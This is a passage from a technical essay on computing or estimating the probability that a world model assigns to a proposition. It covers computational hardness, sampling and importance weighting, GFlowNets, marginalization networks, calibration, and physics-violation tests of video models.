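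Finding the single most probable sequence can also be hard, so even a user who wants only the best guess has no general guarantee of a fast answer. In the example, each sequence that satisfies the formula has probability 1/8, and each of the others has 1/16. The formula therefore has a solution exactly when the most probable sequence satisfies it. Deciding whether a formula has a solution is the standard example of an NP-complete problem. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in it.

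### Conditioning on what happens later

Many questions include information about a later event. For example, an investigator may know that a car arrived safely and ask which road it took. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) shows that conditioning on such information turns a normalized model back into an energy-based one.

An autoregressive model gives each sequence y a probability a(y), and a function b(y) is 1 if y satisfies a given condition and 0 otherwise. The distribution over sequences that satisfy the condition is a(y)b(y)/Z, where Z is the sum of a(y)b(y) over all sequences. Z is therefore the probability that the condition holds. It is also the partition function of an energy-based model in which each allowed sequence has energy −log a(y) and each forbidden one has infinite energy. Computing the probability of a proposition under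 a normalized model is thus the same task as computing a partition function.

Deleting forbidden outcomes as they come up avoids computing Z, but it can distort the probabilities of the outcomes that remain. Suppose a driver takes an icy road or a main road with equal probability, and crashes 90% of the time on the icy road and never on the main road. Safe arrivals make up 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55 of all futures, so the probability of the icy road given a safe arrival is 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. A program that generates the trip step by step and only removes "crash" from the list of next events will still choose the icy road 50% of the time. Pachet and Roy call distortions like this "hidden inferential biases" and warn that most practical systems for generating text or music under constraints have them.

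Kim and colleagues prove that an efficient autoregressive model cannot always fix this. For some models and easily checked conditions, no autoregressive model with polynomial-time steps has exactly the right conditional distribution. The proof assumes that P ≠ NP, meaning that no polynomial-time algorithm solves the NP-complete problems. Their method trains an approximate model and then rejects any output that violates the condition.

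### Easy weights and hard next symbols

*Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of the opposite case, in which sequences have weights that are easy to compute but next-symbol probabilities that are not. Each valid sequence consists of a logical formula, written in bits, followed by values of its variables that make it true. A valid sequence of length n has weight (1/3)^(n+1), and every other sequence has weight zero. To compute a weight, a program only has to check whether the values make the formula true.

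Suppose a model is given a formula and has to predict the next bit, which is the value of the first variable. Lin and colleagues take any formula F and build a larger one with an extra variable in front. The larger formula is true if all its variables are 0, or if the extra variable is 1 and the others satisfy F, so it always has at least one solution. For the formula above with five solutions, the larger one has six, all of equal weight. Five of them begin with 1, so the probability that the next bit is 1 is 5/6. If F had no solutions, that probability would be zero.

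Predicting one bit therefore reveals whether F has a solution. Lin and colleagues show that no autoregressive model can do this for all formulas unless its running time or parameter count grows faster than any polynomial in the sequence length. They assume a stronger version of P ≠ NP that allows for any amount of computation during training, so more data and longer training would not help.

A rough estimate can be as hard to get as the exact probability. By adding more free variables, Lin and colleagues make the probability of a 0 equal to 1 if F has no solution and as small as they like if it has one. Even an estimate within a factor of 100 would then be enough to distinguish the two cases. Sampling gives an estimate in Pachet and Roy's example because their model is easy to run, but the weights in Lin and colleagues' example provide no comparably easy way to draw a sample.

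*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives a simpler example of the same gap. Each document contains the product of two large random primes, followed by the primes themselves. A program can easily produce such documents by choosing the primes and then multiplying them. An autoregressive model has to write the product first, so an accurate one could factor a number supplied as the start of a document. If factoring is as hard as the paper assumes, no efficient autoregressive model comes close to the right distribution.

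The order of events in a video can cause the same problem. The first frames may show a locked safe and later ones the combination, even though somebody chose the combination before filming began. Lin and colleagues point out that an autoregressive model becomes more powerful if it can generate latent variables, such as the combination or the two primes, before the visible sequence. But the probability of a visible sequence then becomes a sum over all the latent values that could have produced it.

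| Kind of model | Scoring a given sequence | Drawing a sample |
|---|---|---|
| Energy-based | Easy | Hard in general |
| Autoregressive | Easy | Easy |
| Autoregressive with latent variables | Hard in general | Easy |

The autoregressive row looks best, but autoregressive models can represent fewer distributions than energy-based models. This theoretical advantage of energy-based models was small in Lin and colleagues' experiments on text. Energy-based models trained from scratch predicted unseen text worse than comparable autoregressive ones. Using an energy to correct an existing autoregressive model improved predictions slightly but consistently on three datasets.

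### Models with easy answers

Some models allow exact answers to many questions. The simplest is a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one. Suppose a working machine has a 10% chance of being broken the next day, and a broken machine has a 50% chance of still being broken the next day. The machine works today, and the proposition is that it will be broken on two consecutive days within the next 30 days.

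There are 2^30 possible histories, or about a billion, but we need only three numbers per day: the probability that the machine works, the probability that it is on its first broken day, and the probability that the proposition is already true. (The first two cover only histories in which the proposition is not yet true.)

| Day | Works | First broken day | Already true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
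| 1 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.860 | 0.090 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 0.819 | 0.086 | 0.095 |

Continuing to day 30 gives a probability of about 76%. The method works because a few numbers summarize everything in the past that affects what the machine does next or whether the proposition is true. Pachet and Roy explain that a general autoregressive model has no such summary, because its next step may depend on the entire history.

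*Probabilistic circuits* extend the idea to tree-structured models and many others. A circuit combines simple distributions through additions and multiplications. It is tractable if the inputs to each addition cover the same variables and the inputs to each multiplication share no variables. *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (2026) identifies the condition on multiplication as the key one. If one factor depends only on pixel x and another only on pixel y, then the sum of f(x)g(y) over all pairs of shades equals the sum of f(x) times the sum of g(y). This replaces 65,536 terms with 512.

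Repeating this step throughout the circuit gives the partition function, or the probability of any values for a chosen set of variables, in a single pass. This takes time proportional to the size of the circuit, whereas the same task is #P-hard for probabilistic models in general (Leland, 2025, *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Tractable Probabilistic Models*). Finding the most probable future remains hard in these circuits unless they satisfy a further condition (*Building Expressive and Tractable Probabilistic Generative Models*, 2024). The probability of an event can therefore be easier to compute than the most probable future, whereas the reverse is usually true with energies.

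The restrictions that make probabilities easy to compute can also make a model less accurate. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* gives an extreme example, a model that treats every word as independent, which makes probabilities easy to compute but represents language poorly. The proposition also needs a suitable structure. A circuit over pixels can easily give the probability that a certain pixel is black, but "the cup breaks" depends on complicated patterns across many pixels and frames. Its probability is easy to compute only if the circuit has a variable for it or if the patterns decompose in the same way as the circuit.

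### Worst cases and ordinary questions

These hardness results are all about the worst case. Under their assumptions, they rule out a fast method that works for every model and every proposition in a broad class, but they do not show that most questions are hard. Even in Pachet and Roy's construction, a formula with 300 variables is easy if it consists only of "A or B or C", because seven eighths of all combinations satisfy it.

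Lin and colleagues leave open whether their result extends from specially constructed distributions to most distributions with easily checked sequences. They connect this question to the average difficulty of NP-complete problems, about which researchers know much less. A general world model would have to handle some hard cases, since a video can show a computer about to print the number of solutions to a formula. No theorem here shows that predicting what happens to a nudged cup is also a hard case.

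## Estimating the two totals by sampling or with a trained network

A program that can't add up the weights of all possible futures can still estimate how the total weight divides between yes and no. It can sample futures when somebody asks the question and count those where the answer is yes, or it can use a network trained in advance to output the two totals.

### Sampling and counting

Suppose a program can draw futures at random, each with the probability that the model gives it. It draws n of them independently and reports the share in which the proposition is true. This is *Monte Carlo* estimation. If the model's exact probability is p, the standard error of the estimate, which measures its typical distance from p, is

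√(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.3 and 1,000 samples, the standard error is 0.014, so the estimate falls between 27% and 33% about 95% of the time. The standard error doesn't depend on the number of possible futures, so if we have a way to draw samples, a question about one-second clips needs no more samples than a question about three cups.

Rare events need many more samples. For p = 0.001, a relative error of 10% means a standard error of 0.0001, which takes 0.001 × 0.999 / 0.0001² = 99,900 independent samples. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the general rule that a probability near 10^−r needs about 10^(r+2) samples for a 10% error. With only 1,000 samples, there is a 37% chance of drawing no yes-future, which would make the estimate zero.

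Robot developers already run into this problem. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) describes a walking robot that fails in about 3.6 out of 10,000 simulated runs, or rollouts. At that rate, one failure appears in about every 2,800 rollouts. Estimating the failure rate with a 10% error takes roughly 100 failures, or about 280,000 rollouts. A guardrail that had to tell a 0.1% risk from a 0.01% risk would need a similar amount of sampling for every action it checked.

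### Drawing samples from energies

An energy-based model only scores the futures it receives, so the program needs a separate way to draw samples. The standard method is *Markov chain Monte Carlo*. The program starts with any future and repeatedly proposes a random change to it. It accepts any change that lowers the energy, and accepts a change that raises the energy by ΔE with probability exp(−βΔE). If it rejects a change, it keeps the current future.

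In the long run, the chain spends time on each future in proportion to its weight, provided that every future is reachable and each proposal is as likely as its reverse. The rule uses only energy differences, so there is no need to compute Z.

In the falling-glass example, the glass stays whole in one future, at energy 0, and breaks in 100 futures, each at energy 2. Suppose that β = 1 and that each proposal picks one of the other 100 futures at random. When the current future is the whole glass, every proposal is a broken one, which the program accepts with probability exp(−2) = 0.135. When the current future is a broken glass, one proposal in 100 is the whole glass, which the program always accepts. In the long run, moves in the two directions balance, so the share f of broken glasses satisfies 0.135 × (1 − f) = 0.01 × f. This gives f = 0.93, the same answer as the totals.

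With video, a jump to a random future would almost always produce noise, so the proposals have to be small changes. The chain can then get stuck, because moving from a video of a bridge holding to one of it collapsing may mean passing through videos that fit neither outcome and have very high energies. At β = 1, the program accepts a change that raises the energy by 20 about twice in a billion tries. Jain, Deleu and colleagues explain in *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2023) that a chain can take exponentially long to move between likely regions when they are small and far apart.

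The error formula also assumes independent samples, but successive samples from the chain resemble each other. If the chain needs 100 steps to produce an effectively independent future, the 99,900 samples require about ten million steps.

### Reweighting samples from another distribution

*Importance sampling* replaces the chain with draws from a distribution q that is easy to sample and whose probabilities are easy to compute. The program corrects for the wrong distribution by dividing each future's weight by its probability under q:

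total(yes) ≈ (1/n) × the sum of exp(−βE(x)) / q(x) over the sampled yes-futures

The same samples also estimate total(no), so the ratio needs no extra sampling. If q picks each of the 101 glass futures with equal probability, each draw of a broken glass contributes 0.135 × 101 = 13.7 to total(yes), and each draw of the whole glass contributes 101 to total(no). Over many draws, the average contributions approach the true totals, 13.53 for yes and 1 for no.

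A good choice of q can reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the probability of a rare event. Suppose a bridge fails in one future out of 1,000, and q makes failures happen half the time without changing their relative probabilities. Each sampled failure then gets a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. Out of 100 samples, about 50 will be failures, give or take 5, so 100 samples give the 10% error that previously required 99,900.

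But computing the 0.002 requires knowing the answer, 0.001. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) notes this circularity and approaches the best q in rounds, using the failures from each round to choose the next q. Another option, used in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026), is to fit a fast approximation of an expensive simulator and use it to predict where the failures are.

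An estimate can be badly wrong if q almost never produces some important kind of failure. Most runs will miss it, and the occasional run that includes it will give it a very large weight. When the model is easy to sample, mixing some of its samples into q limits this error by capping the weights. If a tenth of the draws come from the model, no sample's weight can exceed 10.

*Annealed importance sampling* reaches a difficult distribution through a series of easier ones. At β = 0 every future has a weight of 1, so Z for the glass is the number of futures, 101. At β = 0.5 it is 37.8, and at β = 1 it is 14.5. The program starts each run from a random future and multiplies the run's score by exp(−0.5E). It then takes a few Markov chain steps at β = 0.5 and multiplies the score by exp(−0.5E) again, using the new future's energy. The average score over many runs estimates 0.374 × 0.385 = 0.144,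 the ratio of the last Z to the first. The share of the total score that comes from runs ending in a yes-future estimates P(yes). A real application would use hundreds or thousands of small steps instead of two.

*Bridge sampling* estimates the ratio of two totals from samples of both distributions. One version is

Z₁ / Z₀ = (average of √(w₁/w₀) over samples from distribution 0) / (average of √(w₀/w₁) over samples from distribution 1)

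where w₀ and w₁ are a future's weights in the two distributions. For the glass at β = 0.5 and β = 1, the averages are 0.617 and 1.604, and their ratio is again 0.385. The method works well when the two distributions overlap. It can't compare the yes-set with the no-set directly, because no future belongs to both and the formula becomes 0/0. The program has to go through intermediate distributions that overlap with their neighbours.

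For rare events, a natural way to do this is in stages. Suppose 10% of loads make a bridge sag by 10 centimetres, 10% of those make it sag by 20, and 10% of those make it collapse. Each of these fractions is easy to estimate, and their product is the probability of collapse, 0.001. With independent samples, 2,700 per stage, or 8,100 in all, would give a relative error of 10%. Generating samples that have already passed the earlier stages is difficult, and usually means running a Markov chain within each stage.

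### Questions about sequences

Boyd, Showalter and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, gave the first systematic treatment of such estimates for neural sequence models. They wanted answers to questions like "Will this user open the maps app before the email app?" from models that predict only the next event. They sorted the questions into types and worked out how the computation needed for an exact answer grows with the number of possible events, V, and the number of steps, K. The last column applies their formulas to 88 apps and 11 steps.

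| Question | Exact cost grows as | 88 apps, 11 steps |
|---|---|---|
| What happens next? | 1 | 1 |
| What happens at step K? | V^(K−1) | 2.8 × 10^19 |
| Does event a first happen at step K? | (V−1)^(K−1) | 2.5 × 10^19 |
| Does a happen before b, within K steps? | (V−2)^K | 1.9 × 10^21 |
| Does a happen exactly n times in K steps? | (K choose n) × (V−1)^(K−n) | 1.6 × 10^19 for n = 2 |

Their estimates use a restricted proposal distribution. At each step, the program removes the events that would make the answer "no", rescales the remaining probabilities to add to one, and samples from them, so every sequence it generates is a yes-sequence. For a question such as "a before b", the program first splits the yes-set into parts, one for each step at which a could happen.

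The same shortcut distorted the choice between the icy road and the main road, but importance weights correct the distortion. The weight of a sampled sequence is the product of the probabilities that remained after the removals. A trip on the icy road gets a weight of 0.1, because the program removed a 90% chance of a crash, and a trip on the main road gets a weight of 1. The program picks each road half the time, so the average weight is 0.55, the correct probability of a safe arrival. The icy trips make up 0.05/0.55 of the total weight, or about 9%, the correct share.

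Boyd and colleagues tested the method on Amazon reviews in 29 product categories, records of 88 mobile apps, 98 kinds of student action in online courses, and the text of Shakespeare, split into single characters, of which 67 were distinct. They trained a small recurrent network on each dataset and used each network to predict when a given event would first happen, 3 to 11 steps ahead, for 1,000 different histories. They also tested the method on GPT-2, an early large language model with a vocabulary of 50,257 word pieces.

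With GPT-2, they estimated the probability that a sentence with a given beginning, such as "In my opinion", would end after a certain number of steps, up to 30. For the same amount of computation, their importance sampling had one sixth of the variance of naive sampling, so its typical error, the square root of the variance, was about 2.4 times smaller. On the other datasets, the gain shrank as the number of steps grew.

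They also compared sampling with beam search, which finds a limited number of highly probable yes-sequences and adds up their probabilities. This sum can't exceed the true total, but it omits any sequences the search didn't find. On questions about GPT-2 four steps ahead, with about a thousand model calls each, the median relative error was 82% for beam search and 13% for importance sampling. A hybrid method, which adds up the probabilities of the sequences found by the search and estimates the rest by sampling, was the most accurate on the four smaller datasets.

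These errors measure how far the estimates are from the model's own probability. Boyd and colleagues note that they did not study what happens when the model's probabilities are wrong.

### Success rates from imagined video

Since 2025, robotics researchers have used learned video models for similar counting, to estimate how often a robot's control program, or policy, will succeed at a task. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The video model predicts what the robot's cameras would show after each action, the policy chooses its next action from the predicted frames, and the researchers count how many of the resulting videos end in success. These models generate video directly, so they avoid the problem of sampling from energies, but a sampler built on an energy-based model would face the remaining difficulties too.

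These estimates work well for comparing policies. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), a video model predicted the outcomes of six policies in 90 sessions each, and GPT-5 judged whether each video showed a success. The correlation between the estimated and real success rates was 0.983. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88, from 50 simulated and 20 real trials per policy. With 20 trials, a real success rate near 50% has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so some of the gap between estimated and real rates is probably noise in the real measurements.

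A high correlation doesn't imply correct probabilities. A model that added 20 percentage points to every success rate would still have a correlation of 1. Both video models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) erred in this direction, making the tasks look easier than they were.

*DreamTrue* (2026) examines the problem in 24 combinations of task, difficulty and policy. The baseline video models often showed a robot completing a task after its grasp had failed. On the line fitted to their estimates, a true success rate of 10% would appear as 18%. After extra training to make the video follow the robot's actions more closely, it would appear as 9%, and the average error fell from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. More rollouts would not have corrected the baseline, because they reduce only sampling noise, which is all the standard error formula covers.

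Counting also requires a person or a program to decide whether the proposition is true in each video. *GroundedDream* (2026) uses a trained classifier for this. On test videos with known outcomes, the classifier estimated a success rate of 58.4%, while the actual rate was 55.2%. It recognized 268 of the 276 successes, and the two rates imply that it counted 24 of the 224 failures as successes.

The error is as small as three percentage points only because successes are common. If a policy succeeded once in 1,000 attempts, the same classifier would still label about 11% of the failures as successes, and the estimated success rate would be about 11%. A guardrail that checks imagined futures for rare harm would need a classifier with a false alarm rate well below the probability of that harm.

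### Training a network to output a total

Sampling has to start over for each question, whereas a trained network does most of the computation during training and then answers in one or a few passes. But ordinary training needs examples of the correct output, and nobody can compute the correct totals.

Jain and colleagues describe a way around this. Suppose one network outputs a number S for each situation, and another outputs probabilities π(x) over the futures x, which add to one by construction. Developers train both so that, for every future,

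S × π(x) = weight(x)

Summing this equation over all futures gives S on the left, because the probabilities add to one, and Z on the right. The network's output S must therefore equal Z, even though each training step compares the two sides for only one future and never computes the sum.

*Generative flow networks*, or GFlowNets, apply this idea to objects that a program builds step by step. Yoshua Bengio, who later proposed the Scientist AI, developed them with colleagues in Montreal. Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues (2021), in *GFlowNet Foundations*, compare the weights to water flowing through a network of pipes. All the water enters at the empty object, divides at each building step, and leaves at the finished objects, where the amount must equal the object's weight. One of their training conditions is

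F(s) × P_F(s′ | s) = F(s′) × P_B(s | s′)

Here s is a partly built object and s′ is the same object one step later. F is the flow through each, P_F is the probability of taking that building step from s, and P_B is the probability of returning to s when dismantling s′. For a finished object, F is fixed at that object's weight.

A video that grows one frame at a time can only have come from one shorter video, so P_B is always 1. The condition then makes the flow into each longer video a share of the flow through the shorter one. Summing over all possible next frames shows that the flow through a partial video equals the combined flow through the videos one frame longer. Repeating this step until the videos are complete shows that the flow through a partial video equals the summed weight of all its completions.

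To answer a question, we can make "yes" or "no" the first piece of the object. The flow through "yes" is then total(yes), and the flow through "no" is total(no). For the glass, a flow of 14.53 enters, of which 13.53 goes to "yes" and 1 goes to "no". The answer is the probability that the first building step picks "yes", which is 13.53 / 14.53, or about 0.93. A video that contradicts its label must get a weight of practically zero, so training still needs a reliable way to decide whether the proposition is true in a given video.

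The order matters because the flow through a partial object can be less than the total weight of the finished objects reachable from it. If a program can fill in an image's pixels in any order, it can reach the same finished image by many routes, and each partial image carries only some of the flow. Bengio and colleagues give an example in which the flow through a partial object is 4, but the finished objects reachable from it have a combined weight of 6, because the other 2 units arrive by a route that bypasses it. Putting the answer first avoids this, since every object labelled "yes" then has to pass through the same first step. For questions about other partial objects, Bengio and colleagues propose training a separate flow that starts at each one.

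### How well GFlowNets have worked

In *Generative Flow Networks for Discrete Probabilistic Modeling*, Zhang, Malkin and colleagues (2022) trained an energy-based model and a GFlowNet together. The energies determine how much flow each finished object should receive, and the GFlowNet supplies the samples needed to train the energies. One test used the Ising model, a standard model of magnetism in which neighbouring spins on a grid tend to align or oppose each other. The task was to recover the strength of the interaction between every pair of spins from 2,000 samples of a 10-by-10 grid. The method was more accurate than two Markov chain methods when the interactions were weak and about as accurate when the interactions were strong.

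They also trained models on four sets of black-and-white images. The joint method predicted unseen images better than the best Markov chain method on three of the four sets. On a set of handwritten characters, for example, its average log loss was 112.6, against 115.0 for the Markov chain method. It did worse on one version of the MNIST digits, at 102.4 against 99.4. These experiments test the distribution over whole images, and a model can do well on them even if its total for a particular set of images is wrong.

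The newest large-scale results come from language models. In *GFlowRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with up to 235 billion parameters to produce each answer to a mathematics or programming problem with probability proportional to a weight based on its correctness. An earlier method, FlowRL, used a small network to learn the total for each problem. When Liu, Xu and colleagues replaced that network's output with random numbers, average accuracy was 36.2%, compared with 35.6% for the learned total. The learned total also made training unstable, with the size of the update signal exceeding a million in 55 of 421 steps.

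Their explanation is that the language model starts with extensive knowledge and needs only a few hundred training steps, while the small network has to learn the totals from scratch in the same time. They removed the network and estimated each total from the group of answers already sampled during training. This worked on the largest models, where FlowRL failed to converge.

The total is the answer to a yes-or-no question, even though it is only a by-product for someone who wants good solutions to mathematics problems. The replacement estimate averages the logarithms of the reweighted scores instead of the scores themselves. On average, this gives a value below the true log Z unless the model already samples in the right proportions. The experiment shows that GFlowNet-style sampling can scale to very large models, but its results are discouraging for learning the totals along the way.

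### Marginalization models

A second kind of network gives the probability of a partly specified object. In *Generative Marginalization Models*, Liu, Ramadge and Adams (2024) let each variable hold a value or be blank. Given an image with some pixels blank, the network outputs the log-probability of the visible pixels, which corresponds to summing the probabilities of every way to fill in the blanks.

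In the earlier two-pixel video, white–white had a probability of 0.54 and white–black had 0.06, so the output for white–blank should be 0.60. The general condition is that the probability of a partial object equals the sum of its probabilities with one more blank filled in. To avoid adding up every value, they train a second network that predicts the next variable, and require that

p(visible part) × p(next value | visible part) = p(visible part with the next value)

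If one of the variables records whether a proposition is true, a user can set it to "yes", leave the other variables blank, and get P(yes) in a single pass.

The new networks are much faster than an autoregressive model that can fill in variables in any order. The table gives times for a batch of 128 examples and the correlations between the new networks' estimates and the autoregressive model's.

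| Data | Marginalization model | Autoregressive model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.018 seconds | 132 seconds | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.5 seconds | 2,401 seconds | 0.98 |
| ImageNet at 32 × 32 pixels | 1.2 seconds | 4,995 seconds | 0.98 |
| Wikipedia text | 0.005 seconds | 41 seconds | 0.945 |

They also trained the networks from energies alone. On an Ising model with 100 spins, the marginalization model was slightly less accurate than an autoregressive model and a GFlowNet. With 900 spins, the other two ran out of memory, while the marginalization model reached 0.83 bits per spin, compared with 1.00 for random guessing. *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Lattice Thermodynamics* (2026) applies the same pair of networks to other physics problems.

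The probabilities satisfy the condition only approximately, and a yes-or-no answer is sensitive to small errors. If the estimated log-probability for "yes" is too high by 0.7, its total doubles, and an answer of 50% becomes 67%. The log-probability of a CIFAR-10 photograph is around −6,000, so errors much larger than 0.7 are possible even with a correlation of 0.98. Liu and his co-authors recommend caution with data far from the training examples. In one test, the network had to tell drug molecules from molecules used in light sensors, neither of which it had seen in training. It was right 74% of the time, compared with 79% for the autoregressive model.

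### When a method misses most of the yes-futures

All of these methods can fail in the same way. Suppose a sampler or a trained network finds the whole glass but only 10 of the 100 patterns in which it breaks. Its estimate of total(yes) is then 1.35 instead of 13.53, and it reports

P(yes) = 1.35 / (1.35 + 1) = 0.58

where the right answer is 0.93. In general, the log-odds are off by the logarithm of the share of yes-weight found, divided by the share of no-weight found. Missing nine tenths of both sides would do no harm. The danger is greatest when one answer can come true in a few familiar ways and the other in many unfamiliar ones, which is a fair description of a bridge that either holds or fails.

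A GFlowNet in this state can have zero training loss on every future it generates. It has learned Z = 2.35 and gives each of the ten patterns a probability of 0.135/2.35, and multiplying the two gives exactly the right weight. Bengio and colleagues warn that a GFlowNet trained only on its own samples may miss regions of high weight, and that training needs samples from a distribution that covers every possible object. *Avoid What You Know* (2026) shows a GFlowNet that keeps sampling a region it has already learned well and misrepresents other high-probability regions of a simple two-dimensional distribution.

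*Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (2026) relates the expected training losses to the error in the final distribution. But developers can measure the loss only on the objects they sample, and a loss of zero on eleven futures gives no information about the other ninety.

Other routine checks have the same weakness. A Markov chain confined to the eleven futures settles at 0.58, and so do other chains that start in the same region. In importance sampling, a common check is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is low when a few samples have most of the weight. But if the program draws 50 glass futures with equal probability, there is a 61% chance that none of them is the future in which the glass stays whole. All 50 weights are then identical, the effective sample size is 50, the highest possible, and the reported probability of breaking is 100%.

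Zhang and colleagues use a GFlowNet to propose large changes in a Markov chain by erasing part of an image and repainting it. The chain's acceptance rule corrects for the GFlowNet's errors, and it accepts every proposal from a perfectly trained GFlowNet. A low acceptance rate is therefore a sign of errors in the GFlowNet, but checking the rate can miss some errors, because the rule also accepts every proposal from a GFlowNet that has learned the right proportions among only eleven futures.

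Better diagnostics use futures that the method did not find itself. The most direct one computes how likely the sampler is to generate recordings that were not used in training. For a GFlowNet, Zhang and colleagues estimate this by dismantling the object along several random routes and averaging P_F/P_B, where P_F and P_B are now the probabilities of the whole route. If the sampler can generate only ten of the breakage patterns, nine out of ten recorded breakages will have a probability close to zero. The chance that three independent recordings all show one of those ten patterns is one in 1,000.

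The same recordings can serve as starting points for Markov chains. If a chain started from an unfamiliar breakage and one started from the whole glass still give different shares of yes-futures after a long run, at least one of them hasn't explored enough. A related test uses annealed importance sampling. Forward runs tend to underestimate log Z because they miss regions of high weight, while reverse runs, which start from true samples of the model, tend to overestimate it. A large gap between the two estimates therefore reveals an error. Recordings can replace those samples only to the extent that the model matches the real world.

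On small problems, estimates can be checked against the exact answer. Boyd and colleagues computed exact probabilities for questions up to four steps ahead. Beyond four steps, they had to check against a much longer run of importance sampling, which could miss the same sequences as the short run.

Developers can also try to prevent the failure. Zhang and colleagues take real training examples apart to get building routes that the GFlowNet would rarely take by itself. Jain and colleagues argue that a network may be able to predict where undiscovered regions are if they follow a pattern. For example, if three regions of high weight are at three corners of a rectangle, there may be another at the fourth. Bengio and colleagues don't expect GFlowNets to do much better than Markov chains when there is no such pattern.

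Recorded videos contain only the kinds of outcome that have already happened. For a new bridge design with no recorded failures, the sampler could pass every test on recorded videos and still miss most of the ways the bridge can fail.

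## Training the answers directly on questions with known outcomes

A developer who has many questions with known answers can skip the two totals. The world model computes a representation of each situation, and a small second network, the *answer network*, turns that representation into a number q between 0 and 1. The developer trains the answer network to predict the known answers, usually keeping the world model frozen (unchanged by this training).

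The answer network computes a number that can take any real value and passes it through the logistic function, which also turns a difference of free energies into a probability. The result, q, is the probability of "yes", and 1 − q is the probability of "no", so the two add to one without any sum over futures.

### Why log loss gives the right frequency

The log loss is −log q if the proposition proved true and −log(1 − q) if it proved false. Take all the situations for which the world model computes the same representation r, and let p be the share of them in which the proposition is true. The answer network has to give the same q in all of them, so its average loss is

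L(q) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)), which is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above p, so the loss is lowest at q = p. For example, with p = 0.7, the average loss is 0.611 at q = 0.7, 0.693 at q = 0.5 and 0.765 at q = 0.9.

The best possible output is thus P(yes | r), the frequency of "yes" among situations with representation r. This holds even if the energies have the wrong temperature or an infinite total, because the answer network uses only r. However, getting close to this output takes enough resolved questions and a sufficiently flexible network, and the frequencies have to be the same in use as in training.

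If the loss is the absolute error and a network answers q when the true probability of "yes" is p, the average penalty is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, which is lowest at q = 1 for every p above one half. A network trained with this loss would give the same answer for a 51% chance as for a 99% chance.

### What the representation leaves out

Suppose bridges with sound cables survive a certain load 90% of the time and bridges with corroded cables survive it 10% of the time. The corrosion is barely visible, and the world model computes the same representation for both kinds of bridge. If the kinds are equally common, the best possible output is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

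The answer network then gives every bridge a 50% chance of surviving. This is perfectly calibrated, since half of the bridges survive, but it is useless to an engineer deciding which bridge to close. The average log loss is 0.693, compared with 0.325 for a network that could tell the two kinds of bridge apart. Training on more resolved questions would not lower the loss to that level, because the answer network never receives the information that distinguishes the two kinds.

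World models that predict representations are meant to leave out unpredictable details, but such details can determine the outcome, as the pattern of corrosion does here.

### Rescaling an energy gap

A cheaper variant keeps the model's own energies and fits only two numbers. Let g be an energy gap, the energy of "no" minus the energy of "yes". The developer uses log loss on resolved cases to fit a slope a and an offset b:

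P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × g + b)))

This method is known as Platt scaling. Without an offset it amounts to choosing a temperature, 1/a.

With a slope of a = 1 and an offset of b = 0, a gap of 2 gives a probability of 0.88. Suppose such cases come true only 60% of the time. The log-odds of 60% are 0.405, so with no offset the slope should be 0.405 / 2, or about 0.2. A slope of 1 with an offset of −1.6 would fit these cases equally well, so the developer also needs cases with other gaps. If cases with a gap of −2 come true 40% of the time, a slope of 0.2 and no offset fits both groups. If the cases with a gap of −2 come true 20% of the time instead, the slope should be 0.45 and the offset −0.49.

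Rescaling is the same method with a single number, the gap g, as the representation. It therefore gives any two situations with the same gap the same probability, which is at best P(yes | g).

This is a problem when questions differ in how many futures correspond to each answer. For the falling glass with its 100 ways to break, the gap between the lowest energies is −2, and adding an offset of log 100, or 4.6, gives the correct probability of 93%. A plate with the same energies but only ten ways to break has a true probability of 58%, but the offset fitted to glasses would also give it 93%.

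Developers can fit a separate slope and offset for each kind of question. *EarthJev* (2026), a system that answers questions about very large remote-sensing images, fits a pair for each benchmark. One benchmark has no questions set aside for fitting, so the system reuses the values from two others, which may not suit that benchmark.

Rescaling can't help much when the scores hardly vary. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an average confidence of 0.999 on 2,000 questions about images but answered only 55.6% of them correctly. Rescaling could lower the model's confidence to about 56%, but that confidence would be roughly the same for every answer.

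### Comparing two clips and judging one

Research on intuitive physics shows how much we can learn about a single video from an energy. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) tested V-JEPA, a Meta model that learns by predicting the representations of hidden parts of a video, on pairs of simulated clips that differ in only one event. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen in both clips but comes out again in only one. The model's "surprise" is the distance between the predicted and actual representations of the following frames, which makes it an energy.

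The table gives error rates on 3,600 test videos per property. For single clips, the error rate is the chance that a random impossible clip gets a lower score than a random possible one, so guessing would give 50%.

| Property | Two clips, average surprise | One clip, average surprise | One clip, highest surprise | People, two clips | People, one clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects don't vanish | 0.3% | 38.3% | 19.2% | 12.5% | 24% |
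| Objects keep their shape | 0.0% | 39.2% | 21.9% | 14.5% | 26% |
| Objects move without jumps | 0.1% | 37.1% | 29.7% | 30% | 38% |

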